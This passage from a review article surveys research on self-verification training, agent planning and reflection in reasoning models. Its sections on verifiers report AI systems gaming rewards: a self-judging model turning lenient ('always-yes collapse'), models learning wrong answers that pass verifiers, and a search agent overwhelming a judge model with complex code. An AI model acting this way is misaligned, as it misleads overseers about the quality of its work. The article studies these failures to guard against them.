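Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, went further and rewarded models only for correctly judging their own answers to maths problems. A program determined which answers were right by checking them against a key. Each batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so approving every answer would be correct only half the time. The researchers trained other copies of the same models only to solve problems, for the same 1,000 steps, and compared the two groups on six sets of maths problems.

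| | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to verify | Tokens per answer, trained to solve | Tokens per answer, trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Skill gained from verification training carried over to solving problems, and the solutions were much shorter. Chen, Wang and colleagues argue that training to solve does not improve verification in turn, but their evidence is weaker for the largest model. When the models judged another model's solutions, verification training raised the 1.5B model's accuracy from 45.6% to 62.3%, while training to solve left it at 46.0%. In the 7B model, training to solve raised accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8%, almost as much as verification training did (69.5%). Alternating between the two kinds of training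 beat training to solve alone by 0.9 to 2.5 points.

The method also discards any problem for which all the model's answers are wrong, because such problems are usually too hard for the model and it learns little from them. The model therefore gets no practice at rejecting answers to problems it cannot solve, which is where Zhou and colleagues found that judges do worst.

### A verifier for proofs

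S²R and the verdict-only method rely on final answers that a program can compare with an answer key, but a proof has no such answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a verifier to judge proofs instead. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier lists a proof's faults and predicts its score, and it earns more reward the closer its prediction is to the mathematicians' score.

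Under this reward scheme, the verifier can earn the full reward by giving a bad proof a zero for a fault that isn't there. Mathematicians therefore graded the verifier's criticisms too, and the researchers used these grades to train a meta-verifier, which judges whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The meta-verifier's average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the same meta-verifier had supplied the reward, so its grades may overstate the improvement.

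The proof generator writes a proof followed by an assessment of it. For output in the required format, its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

where *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the generator's own score, and *m* is the meta-verifier's grade for the assessment. Suppose *m* is 1. A generator that writes a worthless proof and admits it earns 0.24, and one that claims the proof is perfect earns nothing. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. Honesty about a bad proof therefore always pays something, but fixing the proof pays more. Before this training, the generator tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

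The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in North America, it scored 118 out of 120; the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs. Finding them took a great deal of computing. The model started with 64 proofs per problem, wrote 64 assessments of each, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks.

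The medals alone don't show that the training was necessary, because Huang and Yang's untrained loop also solved five of the 2025 Olympiad problems, using other models. The failures are more informative, because the generator usually identified real faults in its own proofs of problems it didn't fully solve. The proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks. These results are encouraging, but there were too few failures to estimate a false-acceptance rate.

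### Letting a teacher take over

An agent's work is harder to reward step by step because each run involves many commands. Luo and colleagues had found that command-line agents miss about four in ten of their wrong candidates. They then developed student-conditioned verification distillation, a way to copy good checking without the distribution shift that Kumar and colleagues described.

The student, a smaller model, works on a task until it has a complete candidate solution. A stronger teacher, GLM-5.2, then takes over with the same history and files. The researchers give it a temporary instruction to verify the candidate, repair any fault and check again. They keep the run only if the final result passes the task's official evaluator, and they delete the temporary instruction. The student then trains on the run, learning to reproduce only the teacher's part, while its own part stays in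 the prompt as context.

For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained the same students on the teacher's whole runs, using the same tasks and the same number of examples. They tested all the models on TerminalBench2.1 and on SWE-bench Verified, whose software problems were not part of the training.

| % solved | Terminal, before | Terminal, whole runs | Terminal, checking only | SWE-bench, before | SWE-bench, whole runs | SWE-bench, checking only |
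|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6 | 27.7 | 36.3 | 62.0 | 36.1 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 64.1 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2 | 45.3 | 49.8 | 65.7 | 53.5 | 70.0 |

Learning only the teacher's checks and repairs raised the students' scores on the command-line tasks by 9.74 to 16.85 points, 4.5 to 8.6 points more than copying whole runs did. The difference was larger on SWE-bench Verified, where copying whole runs lowered the students' scores by 6 to 26 points. Learning only the checks and repairs lowered the smallest model's score by 2 points and raised the others' by 2 and 4.

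Luo and colleagues also varied who wrote the first part of the run. The 9B student solved 33.3% of the command-line tasks when it had learned from repairs to its own candidates, and 29.2% when the teacher had written both the candidates and the repairs. This difference fits the distribution-shift explanation, but it comes from three test runs of one model. Checking accounted for only part of the improvement. Averaged over the three students, first candidates were right 5.5 percentage points more often, and the net gain after the first candidate grew by 7.2 points. Learning to check seems to have improved the initial attempt, as in Chen, Wang and colleagues' work.

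This method needs a teacher that is better than the student, so it is little help to a developer whose model is already the strongest available. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, avoid this problem by making the model its own teacher. One copy of Qwen3-8B sees the reference solution and criticises an attempt by comparing the two. A second copy, which sees only the attempt, learns to produce the same criticism. Training the second copy to imitate the first copy's text did not help. The second copy had to write its own criticisms and learn to match the probabilities that the first would give them, so it was again trained on its own output.

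On science problems that Qwen3-8B had failed on every earlier attempt, accuracy was 1.5% without verification, 2.1% with an untrained verifier and 21.0% with the trained one. With the untrained verifier, verification scores on maths problems kept rising with each round, but accuracy did not. Rewarding the verifier only for correct verdicts helped little, which suggests the content of the criticism matters. When the researchers told the solver truthfully whether each answer was right, feedback from the trained verifier still added 3.2 points more than feedback from the untrained one on the easier maths problems.

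### Does the skill transfer?

SWE-bench Verified is the most demanding of these transfer tests because it uses a different harness as well as different tasks. But the tasks are still programming tasks, and the gains on them are small.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with S²R on maths also improved its scores outside maths. It went from 37.9% to 61.6% on logic problems and from 61.1% to 90.8% on questions that combine several everyday facts. The ordinary instruction-trained version of the same model scored 61.6% and 81.2%, so much of the improvement could come from learning to answer questions properly. The S²R model's clearest advantage over that version was in predicting what a program does, where it scored 50.9% compared with 28.0%. These tests only measure how many tasks a model solves, so they don't show whether it judged its own answers more reliably in the new subjects.

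Verdicts may also depend on the prompt used to ask for them. In *When to Rethink*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a small vision-language model check its answers to questions about images. The best of eight prompts differed between sets of questions, and on one set, changing the prompt raised final accuracy from 47.2% to 52.4%. They therefore trained the model on five prompts at once and averaged its verdicts, but this training again used answers known to be right or wrong.

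### Training without an answer key

Every method described so far gets its reward or examples from an answer key, a reference solution, an official evaluator or expert grades. Many tasks have none of these, but a model could instead reward itself. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions such as a word limit or a required keyword. The model wrote a response, judged it against a checklist, and earned a reward for each item it marked as satisfied. After 400 training steps, its score on an independent, rule-based test had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%.

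The model could raise this reward by writing better responses or by judging them more leniently. Both changed the same weights, and nothing in the training favored better responses. Dash and colleagues call the result always-yes collapse. Keeping the judge fixed prevents it from becoming more lenient, but this model didn't improve when the judge was a frozen copy of the original model. Its score after 200 steps was 73.8%, compared with 82.4% using a separate 20-billion-parameter judge and 87.2% using exact rules.

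Dash and colleagues stabilised self-judging by also training the model on checklist items with known labels and penalising "yes" votes on responses that failed overall. The best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps, but this improvement relied on the kind of labelled examples that self-judging was supposed to replace.

Another way to train a model without an answer key is to treat its most common answer as correct and reward it for giving that answer. If 60% of a model's answers to a problem are the same wrong number, this reward pushes that share towards 100%. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove under simplifying assumptions that the model ends up giving only its initial majority answer. In their experiments, a small Qwen model at first improved as fast as one trained with real answers. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy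 fell, and training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings they found. Training on 128 problems or fewer avoided the collapse.

Self-judging did work in one of their tests, which used Countdown, an easily checked puzzle like the Game of 24 but with varying targets. The model's verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as it found wrong solutions that it would approve. Their accuracy then recovered, and the model kept solving more puzzles. He and colleagues conclude that checks that are much easier than the task may support longer training, but they showed this only for Countdown and small models.

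### When the verifier can be fooled

A separate verifier removes the incentive to become lenient, but the model can still learn what the verifier gets wrong. Following the set-up in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), suppose the verifier accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. The average reward is then

$$P(\text{accepted}) = P(\text{right}) + P(\text{wrong but accepted})$$

Training can increase either term. A verifier that accepts 2% of wrong answers before training may accept a much larger share afterwards, because the model can learn to produce wrong answers that pass.

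*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures this on medical and scientific questions. With GPT-4o-mini as the training verifier, the reward rose steeply, but scores from a separate panel of judges rose much less and then levelled off. In the medical runs, the panel initially rejected about 39% of the newly awarded credit, and this share rose by about 25 points during training. A stronger verifier reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

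Agents can exploit a judge in stranger ways. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that, during training, an agent doing search tasks learned to fill its submissions with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge model and led it to accept wrong results. Adding a check on the submissions' style stopped this trick. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends scoring the trained model a second time with verifiers that were not used in training, because a real improvement should show up in both sets of scores.

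### When the model outgrows its verifier

A verifier that works today may fail on the next version of the generator, whose mistakes will be more subtle. Shao and colleagues respond by retraining the verifier on the generator's newest proofs. Human grading became too slow for this, so they automated the grading. The verifier examines each proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviews every reported fault. If the meta-verifier upholds enough of the examinations that gave the lowest score, the proof receives that score. If no examination finds a genuine fault, the proof counts as correct. The remaining proofs go to a person or are left out.

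In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figures. The procedure is risky because it counts a proof as correct when it finds no fault. If the verifier always misses a certain kind of error, as in Han's model of repeated checks, proofs with that error enter its training data as examples of good work, and it learns to miss the error more confidently. Occasional human grading would be one way to detect this.

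A verifier can be smaller than the model it checks. In Wu and Raghunathan's experiments, an 8-billion-parameter solver reached 27.4% on hard maths problems with a trained verifier of the same size, and 26.4% with a trained verifier half that size. With an untrained 8-billion-parameter verifier, it reached 20.6%. However, the smaller verifier had learned from reference solutions, which don't exist for open research problems.

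## When does a separate planning stage help?

A plan can prevent a mistake that a later check would otherwise have to catch, but it can also commit an agent to a bad approach before the agent knows much about the task. Whether a plan helps depends partly on where it comes from, and developers use the word "plan" for three different things.

A developer can write the plan in advance, as a workflow in the agent's instructions. For every bug fix, the workflow might have the agent find the faulty code, reproduce the bug, change the code and test the change. An agent can also write its own plan for a specific task, such as opening the login code and adding a case for missing passwords. Or the plan can come from outside the agent, either from another agent, like the planner in Anthropic's harness, or from a search program that works out the steps by fixed rules. Results for one kind of plan often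 don't carry over to the others, because the plans go wrong for different reasons.

### How often to plan

Paglieri and colleagues tested self-written plans in two environments. One was Crafter, a survival game modelled on Minecraft in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights off creatures. The other was a search through a network in which the agent sees only nearby points, so it often reaches dead ends. They ran Llama-3.3-70B from 100 random starting conditions in each environment.

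In one version, the model never wrote a plan and only named its next action. In the others, it wrote a new plan at every step, every second step, every fourth step and so on, and followed the latest plan in between. In both environments, the agent did best when it planned at an intermediate frequency, and worse as it planned more often than that. In the network search, the agent that planned at every step also retraced its path most often, as you'd expect if each new plan replaced the last before the agent could benefit from it. The general pattern was the same with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in another text game.

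The agent that never planned wrote no reasoning before acting. Its poor results may therefore be due to the lack of written reasoning as much as the lack of a plan. This doesn't affect the comparison between frequent and occasional planning.

Paglieri and colleagues explain the pattern with a cost-benefit rule. Let *V*(*c*, *p*) be the reward an agent can expect from now on if it follows plan *p* in situation *c*. The benefit of replanning is the expected improvement over keeping the old plan:

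$$A_{\text{plan}} = \mathbb{E}\left[V(c, p_{\text{new}}) - V(c, p_{\text{old}})\right]$$

The agent should replan only if this benefit exceeds the cost:

$$C_{\text{plan}} = C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}$$

The first two terms are the expense of writing the plan and the delay it causes. The third is the harm done by changing direction too often:

$$C_{\text{noise}} = k \cdot f \cdot (1 - \bar{Q})$$

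Here *f* is how often the agent plans, *Q̄* is the average quality of its plans, and *k* is a constant. Frequent planning therefore does more damage when the plans are poor.

Suppose a bug fix is worth $20, and a new plan would raise the chance of success from 60% to 65%. The expected benefit of the plan is $1. If it costs 50 cents (20 in tokens, 10 in delay and 20 in disruption), the agent should write it. One step later, little has changed, and another plan would add only one percentage point. The benefit is now 20 cents, which is less than the 50-cent cost, so the agent should keep its current plan. An unexpected result, such as discovering that the login code is in a different program, would raise the benefit of replanning again.

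The rule describes the trade-off, but an agent can't apply it directly because the value of an untried plan is unknown. The experiments also tested only part of the rule. Both environments paused until the agent moved, so delay carried no penalty, and Paglieri and colleagues used backtracking as a proxy for instability.

### Training an agent to decide when to plan

Models told to plan "only when necessary" tended to plan at every step or not at all. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to decide when to plan in Crafter.

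The larger Llama model first played 1,024 games, planning every 2 to 12 steps. One copy of the smaller model learned to reproduce its plans and actions, while another learned the same actions with the plans deleted. The copy that saw the plans got further in the game. Reinforcement learning then rewarded each copy for progress, and the objective for the planning copy subtracted a penalty for the length of its plans.

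The planning copy was still ahead after this second stage. But planning helped only once the model had seen examples of how to do it. When the researchers skipped the imitation stage and applied reinforcement learning to the original model, the version that could plan did worse than the version that couldn't.

The trained agent earned an average reward of 0.387, slightly more than the 0.379 of the untrained 70-billion-parameter model, and wrote 85% fewer tokens. Unlike the larger model, it had practised the game, so planning alone can't explain its results. According to a language model's assessment, the agent completed only 20% of its plans and dropped 41% because circumstances changed. Many of the plans probably served mainly to guide the next few moves.

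When Paglieri and colleagues raised the penalty for planning, the agent wrote fewer plans without losing much performance. They suggest that it had begun to plan implicitly, in its weights. When a person supplied the plans, the agent collected diamonds and so completed the game, which it never did alone. This suggests that the agent was limited more by its own strategy than by its ability to carry out instructions, although the person could also respond to events during the game.

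### Criticising a plan before acting

The agents in Crafter acted on their plans without reviewing them. *PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added a reflection stage between writing a plan and taking the first action. Reviewing a plan before acting is most useful when actions, such as deleting a file, are hard to undo.

A reviewer at that point has no results to examine, so the researchers gave it a list of common planning errors. To compile the list, they ran an agent three times on each practice question and selected those where it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. A language model compared the successful and failed runs and described the difference. After merging and manual editing, three errors remained: not checking an answer against every condition in the question, choosing an unsuitable tool, and reading sources too superficially.

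The reviewer compares each plan with this list and revises the plan if necessary. If the agent gets stuck later, it writes a new plan, which the reviewer also checks. The harness forces a new plan after 6 and 12 steps if the agent hasn't recently written one itself. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 on the 165 questions in the GAIA validation set.

| Version | Questions solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
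| Basic agent | 76 | 46.1% |
| With Reflexion | 82 | 49.7% |
| With Self-Refine | 82 | 49.7% |
| PreFlect without the list of errors | 83 | 50.3% |
| PreFlect without replanning | 85 | 51.5% |
| Full PreFlect | 96 | 58.2% |

The basic workflow already includes a plan, so these figures measure the value of reviewing and replacing plans, not of having one. Without the list of errors, PreFlect solved only one more question than Reflexion or Self-Refine. A general request to criticise the plan therefore seems to add little, like a general request to review an answer.

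The differences between the last three rows are small enough to be partly chance. The overall gain is better supported, because Wang, Cao and colleagues also found it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score rose from 83 questions to 98, and in a different harness, OWL, where the score rose from 83 to 100. With GPT-4.1, PreFlect raised the cost of running the full set from $46 to $54.

The reviewer reported a critical error in 74% of the plans it reviewed. The researchers did not test how many of those plans would have failed, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. A false alarm should do less harm during planning than after the work is finished, because the agent has written only a few lines of text. But an unnecessary revision can still replace a good plan with a worse one.

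One success shows how much the reviewer can gain from feedback. The agent had to find the meaning of a symbol in the banner of a website that no longer existed. After spending 14 steps on dead links and irrelevant results, it planned to retrieve an archived image of the banner. The reviewer objected that the agent's tool for visiting pages could not retrieve images, and suggested reading the archived page's source text instead. The agent found the answer within three more steps. Although the review came before the next action, the reviewer had much more information than it would have had at the start because it could draw on the 14 failed steps.

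### Workflows written by the developer

A developer who writes a workflow into the agent's instructions can't know what a particular task will need, and the agent may ignore the workflow anyway. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied both problems in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a harness for repairing software. Its standard instructions tell the model to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch with tests, but nothing enforces this order.

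They tested GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a 24-billion-parameter coding model, under eight sets of instructions. The table summarises the results on 497 problems from SWE-bench Verified.

| Instructions | Problems solved, compared with the standard plan |
|---|---|
| No plan | Fewer for all four models: slightly fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral, many fewer for the DeepSeek models |
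| Reproduction removed | Fewer for all four, with a notable drop for GPT-5 mini and Devstral |
| Validation removed | Fewer, though Devstral lost less than it did without reproduction |
| Existing tests run at the start and end | Slightly fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral, a larger drop for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Summary of changes added at the end | Little change in how most models worked |
| Patching moved before reproduction | Moderately fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral; DeepSeek-V3 went from 38.3% to 38% |
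| Standard plan repeated every five steps | More for all four |

To measure how closely the agents followed each plan, the researchers labelled every action with its phase and calculated three scores. One is the share of planned phases that appear in the run. Another is the share of phases that first appear in the right order. The last falls when the agent does things outside the plan. Overall compliance is their geometric mean:

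$$PC = (PPC \times POC \times PPF)^{1/3}$$

In one run, the agent covered all four phases but started reproduction before looking through the code. Three of the four phases were in order, so its order score was 0.75. If it did nothing outside the plan, its overall compliance was the cube root of 0.75, or about 0.91.

Devstral and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan significantly more closely on problems they solved than on those they didn't, but the other two models showed no significant relationship between compliance and success. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction step on easy problems and followed the full plan on hard ones, so close compliance was partly a sign that it was having trouble.

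With no plan in the prompt, Devstral still mostly went through all four phases, and GPT-5 mini often did everything except reproduction. Removing the plan reduced their performance only a little because it mostly described what they did anyway. Without the plan, the DeepSeek models tended to find some relevant code, patch it and stop. Their performance fell the most, even though they had followed the standard plan less closely than Devstral. Even a plan that they only partly followed seems to have kept them from finishing too early.

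### Why a poor plan can be worse than none

Removing one phase from the plan often did more harm than removing the whole plan. An incomplete plan can suppress useful behavior that a model would show by default with no plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral reproduced the bug more consistently with no plan than with a plan that omitted only reproduction. They seem to have treated the remaining phases as a complete list. The DeepSeek models rarely reproduced bugs unprompted, so they had no default behavior to make up for the missing phase.

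DeepSeek-R1's results are weak evidence for this explanation, because it repeatedly made faulty tool calls under several of the altered plans and many of its runs ended early. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues conclude that these errors prevented them from judging the plan, at least when they added existing tests.

Running a project's existing tests before changing anything hurt DeepSeek-V3's performance, although programmers consider it good practice. The tests produced a lot of output early in the run, and the model tended to work on problems with the test environment instead of the bug. GPT-5 mini and Devstral often ran existing tests without being told to, and the extra phases made little difference to them. Correct advice that suits one model can therefore distract another.

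Each model also solved some problems only without the standard plan, from 11 for DeepSeek-R1 to 34 for GPT-5 mini. Much of this was luck, as between 4 and 16 problems remained for each model after the researchers excluded those with inconsistent results. In the cases they examined, the model following the plan wrote an incorrect test to reproduce the bug, then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and got the patch right. The models may also have remembered some of these fixes from training, since the problems and their solutions are public.

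Liu, Dehghan and colleagues repeated the experiments on 266 problems from SWE-bench Pro to reduce the risk that the models remembered the solutions. Plan compliance was 13% lower on average. The DeepSeek models kept moving between reading and patching and often never reached validation. The four models solved almost none of these problems, so the experiment is better evidence of how agents behave on hard problems than of whether a plan helps solve them. The results suggest that a four-phase outline gives too little guidance when the difficulty lies within one phase.

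Repeating the plan every five steps was the only change that helped every model. As a run gets longer, error messages and file contents accumulate, so the original instructions make up a smaller part of the prompt. The reminders stopped agents from going into unrelated directories. Measured compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3, but the scores depend mainly on whether each phase appears and when it first appears, so they would not show whether an agent strayed from the plan after covering every phase.

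A second agent can also watch for this kind of drift. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), an advisor intervenes while a coding agent works. Without it, 86% of runs on SWE-bench Pro and 78% on SWE-bench Verified drifted. The advisor reduced the share of runs with blocking drifts from 56% to 34% on Pro and from 40% to 14% on Verified. An agent can drift less without following the standard plan more closely. Some successful runs with the advisor included more actions outside the plan, and those actions appeared to be useful.

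### Is step-by-step reasoning short-sighted?

Reminders keep an agent on a plan, but they don't help it choose between actions whose consequences appear much later. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that agents which reason one step at a time are bad at this by design. At each step, they say, such an agent picks the action that looks best now:

$$\pi_{\text{greedy}}(s) = \arg\max_{a}\, \hat{r}(s, a, s')$$

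Here *s* is the current state, *a* is a possible action, *s*′ is the state it leads to, and *r̂* is a score for that single step.

Suppose an agent must find where a film's director went to university by following links between facts. It needs to follow the film's "directed by" link, but another link, "set at university", looks more relevant to the question. An agent that scores each link separately may follow the wrong one and never return to the right one.

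The paper proves that choosing actions one step at a time by score can go arbitrarily wrong. If one action scores higher than another, someone can construct an environment in which the higher-scoring action leads to no reward and the other leads to a reward of any size. Beam search, which keeps several partial paths at once, has the same weakness, because enough high-scoring wrong actions can push out the right one. Looking just one step further ahead solves some problems that no step-by-step method can. These are worst-case proofs, so they don't establish how often such problems occur in real tasks. A short lookahead could also fail if the reward is delayed longer.

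The experiments used questions that require an agent to follow links through a database of facts. The researchers made sure each question had a reachable answer and varied only the method of choosing actions. FLARE is their own search method. The accuracy column in the table is for ComplexWebQuestions, averaged over four models and two harnesses. The other columns combine several question sets.

| | Accuracy | Took a planted trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Recovered from first error |
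|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 59.8% | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 66.5% | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

The researchers also forced the first move. The methods they compared performed equally well when that move was correct, and all of them failed when it was a trap. This is good evidence that the early choice caused the later failures, at least on these questions.

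FLARE simulates possible futures before each action. The model proposes a few actions, and the search follows them for three steps by default. The model then compares and scores the resulting paths. Each score counts towards the actions that led to it, so a first action that usually leads to high-scoring paths gets a high value. The agent takes only the best first action, then searches again from the new state.

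Shortlisting actions and remembering earlier path scores both reduce the number of tokens the method needs. The full method reached 74.9% accuracy with about 21,000 tokens. When the search considered every action instead of a shortlist, accuracy fell to 69.5%, and the search needed 61,000 tokens to recover the lost accuracy. Without a memory of earlier path scores, the method needed 34,000 tokens to reach almost the same accuracy (74.6%), and it reached 72.7% when it used about as many tokens as the full method.

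On ALFWorld, the household game that Reflexion also used, ReAct succeeded on 61.3% of tasks and ReAct with FLARE on 77.8%. A related tree search that committed to a whole sequence of actions scored 73.5%. Replanning after every action therefore seems to have helped here, whereas it hurt performance in Crafter, possibly because FLARE compares simulated outcomes before changing course, so its new plans are less arbitrary than ones the model simply writes out. In the cost-benefit rule, a higher plan quality *Q̄* lowers the penalty for frequent planning.

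The argument's main weakness is its definition of reasoning. A model that writes out its thoughts can consider what an action will lead to, and when it does, it isn't choosing by a purely local score. In the same ALFWorld comparison, a model trained with reinforcement learning to think scored 77.4%, almost the same as FLARE. The paper describes that model as having partial lookahead. The results support considering consequences before committing to an action, but they don't show that this requires a separate search.

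FLARE also depends on the model's judgement, because the model scores the simulated paths. It needs a way to simulate actions, too. Simulation is simple in a database of facts, where following a link always gives the same result, but much harder when the next step depends on a customer's reply.

### Planning by search

For some tasks, a program can work out the plan without asking the model which step looks best. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) do this for agents that call many tools. They use a classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions from a starting state to a goal.

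Suppose a user asks for the weather in Paris and Nice next Monday, and in Nice on Tuesday. The forecast tool needs coordinates and a calendar date. One tool turns a city name into coordinates, and another turns "next Monday" into a date. The system handles the request as follows:

1. A program reads the tool descriptions and records what each tool needs and what it can supply.
2. A language model turns the request into three goals, one for each forecast.
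3. The planner searches for the shortest sequence of calls that meets the goals. It finds that a city lookup and a date lookup must come before the forecasts.
4. A language model carries out the plan and adds calls that the planner could not foresee.
5. A program checks each call before it runs, and after each requested forecast a language model checks whether the result matches the request.

The planner records only that some coordinates are available, not which city they belong to, because tool outputs aren't available during planning. Its plan for this request therefore has five calls: one city lookup, one date lookup and three forecasts. While carrying out the plan, the model adds a second city lookup and a second date lookup, bringing the total to seven. The checking program accepts added calls only if the rest of the plan can still run.

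Across four sets of tool-use tasks, the system beat a standard tool-calling agent in all 15 comparisons, by up to 28.9 points. But the two differ in much more than the planner, because the system also requires a source for every argument in a call and verifies each result. A better test of the planner replaced only that part with a language model that wrote the plan. This lowered scores by up to 16.8 points, and by less with GPT-5 mini.

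Shrestha and colleagues also tried a simpler program that only traces which tools supply inputs to others. It kept most of the gain, so the benefit came mainly from getting the dependencies between tools right, which doesn't require a sophisticated search. Full search added more when one action could undo the conditions another needed, such as switching off a phone's mobile connection before sending a message.

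The planner depends on accurate inputs. If the language model misreads the request, the search will find a valid plan for the wrong goal. The tool descriptions may omit a rule, in which case the developer has to add it. The system checks whether a call concerned the right city or customer only after making the call, which is too late if the call cancelled an order.

### Conditions for a useful plan

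Planning can help more on long tasks, since an early mistake can affect many later steps. In the database experiments, the disadvantage of choosing one step at a time grew as questions required more links. But a plan also has to address whatever makes the task difficult, so length alone doesn't determine whether planning helps. PreFlect helped on the easiest GAIA questions as well as the hardest, and the standard repair plan guided agents poorly on the longer problems of SWE-bench Pro.

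The value of a separate planning stage also depends on whether the agent can recover from a mistake. A wrong edit to the login code is easy to reverse, and a failed test will often reveal it, so the agent may do as well by trying the edit and looking at the result. Reviewing the plan first makes more sense when moving every customer's password to a new database, because some errors would be hard or impossible to undo. However, none of these studies directly compared reversible and irreversible tasks.

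The plan should also suit the model. GPT-5 mini lost little without the standard plan, and it depended less than other models on the classical planner. An instruction that helps a weaker model may therefore repeat or disrupt what a stronger one already does. Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, so a developer with a newer model can't assume that the same plan still helps. The developer can test this by running the model without a plan, seeing which steps it misses, and then checking whether a plan that adds those steps improves the results.

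## When do separate stages repeat the model's own thinking?

A reasoning model often reviews its work without being told to. Before it answers a maths problem, it may reach a result, write something like "Wait, let me check", and go over the problem again. A separate reflection stage then reviews the same answer again. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on what the built-in review achieved.

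### Reflection inside the reasoning

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied reflection in eight open-weight reasoning models. They collected 3,427 responses from each model to five sets of competition and school maths problems. Another language model marked every line of the thinking that offered a possible final answer, and the researchers counted everything after the first such line as reflection.

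More than 90% of the models' reflections ended with the same answer as before, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Depending on the model, the text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 2% figure understates the value of reflection because it counts every repetition separately. If a model corrects a wrong answer and then confirms the new one four times, only one of its five reflections counts as a correction, even though the final answer changed from wrong to right. A gain of a few points also matters more when accuracy is already high. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, it used 29.9% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, which means about a quarter more errors. Allowing more reflection on problems that seemed likely to need it reduced the loss to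 2.9 points and still saved 24.5% of the tokens.

*ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted any step with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me check" as reflection, wherever it came in the reasoning. By this measure, reflection made up 23.2% of an 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning tokens on GSM8K and 35.9% on the harder MATH-500. Responses with more reflection were less often right, but harder questions lead to more reflection, so this doesn't show that reflection does harm. The researchers therefore varied how much the models reflected on the same questions.

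To do this, they averaged the model's internal activations at the start of reflection steps and at the start of other steps. The difference between the two averages, *d*, gave them a direction associated with reflection. At the start of each new step, they then changed the activations *z* to

$$z' = z + \lambda d$$

A negative λ makes the model less likely to begin a reflection, and a positive one makes it more likely. These are the changes under the strongest suppression they reported, averaged over ten runs:

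| Model | Tokens, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K | Tokens, MATH-500 | Accuracy, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −48.5% | −1.75 points | −31.6% | −3.84 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −43.2% | −0.08 points | −32.2% | −2.22 points |
| QwQ-32B | −32.4% | −0.14 points | −20.9% | −0.34 points |

The paper's headline saving of 43.2% comes from the 14B model on grade-school problems. On MATH-500, the same setting lowered that model's score by more than two points. Only QwQ-32B, the largest of the three models, kept almost all of its score on both sets. Encouraging extra reflection made the 14B model write 75% more tokens on MATH-500 and raised its score by only 0.42 points.

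The suppression probably removed more than reflection. On GSM8K, it cut the 8B model's tokens by 48.5%, about twice the share that Yan and colleagues had labelled as reflection. A single "Wait" can lead to several steps of recalculation that contain none of the listed phrases, and those steps would disappear with it.

Kang and colleagues found more reflection on easy problems, but they counted only reflection that came after the model's first answer. On a hard problem, a model may do much of its checking before that point, which could explain why the two studies seem to disagree about when models reflect.

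### Useful in training, less useful afterwards

Models trained on reflective text do better, which is odd if reflection seldom changes an answer. To find out why, Kang and colleagues trained two small models on solutions written by reasoning models. They made separate training sets by cutting the thinking off at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. All the solutions were correct. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the most reflection covered only about half as many problems as the set with the least.

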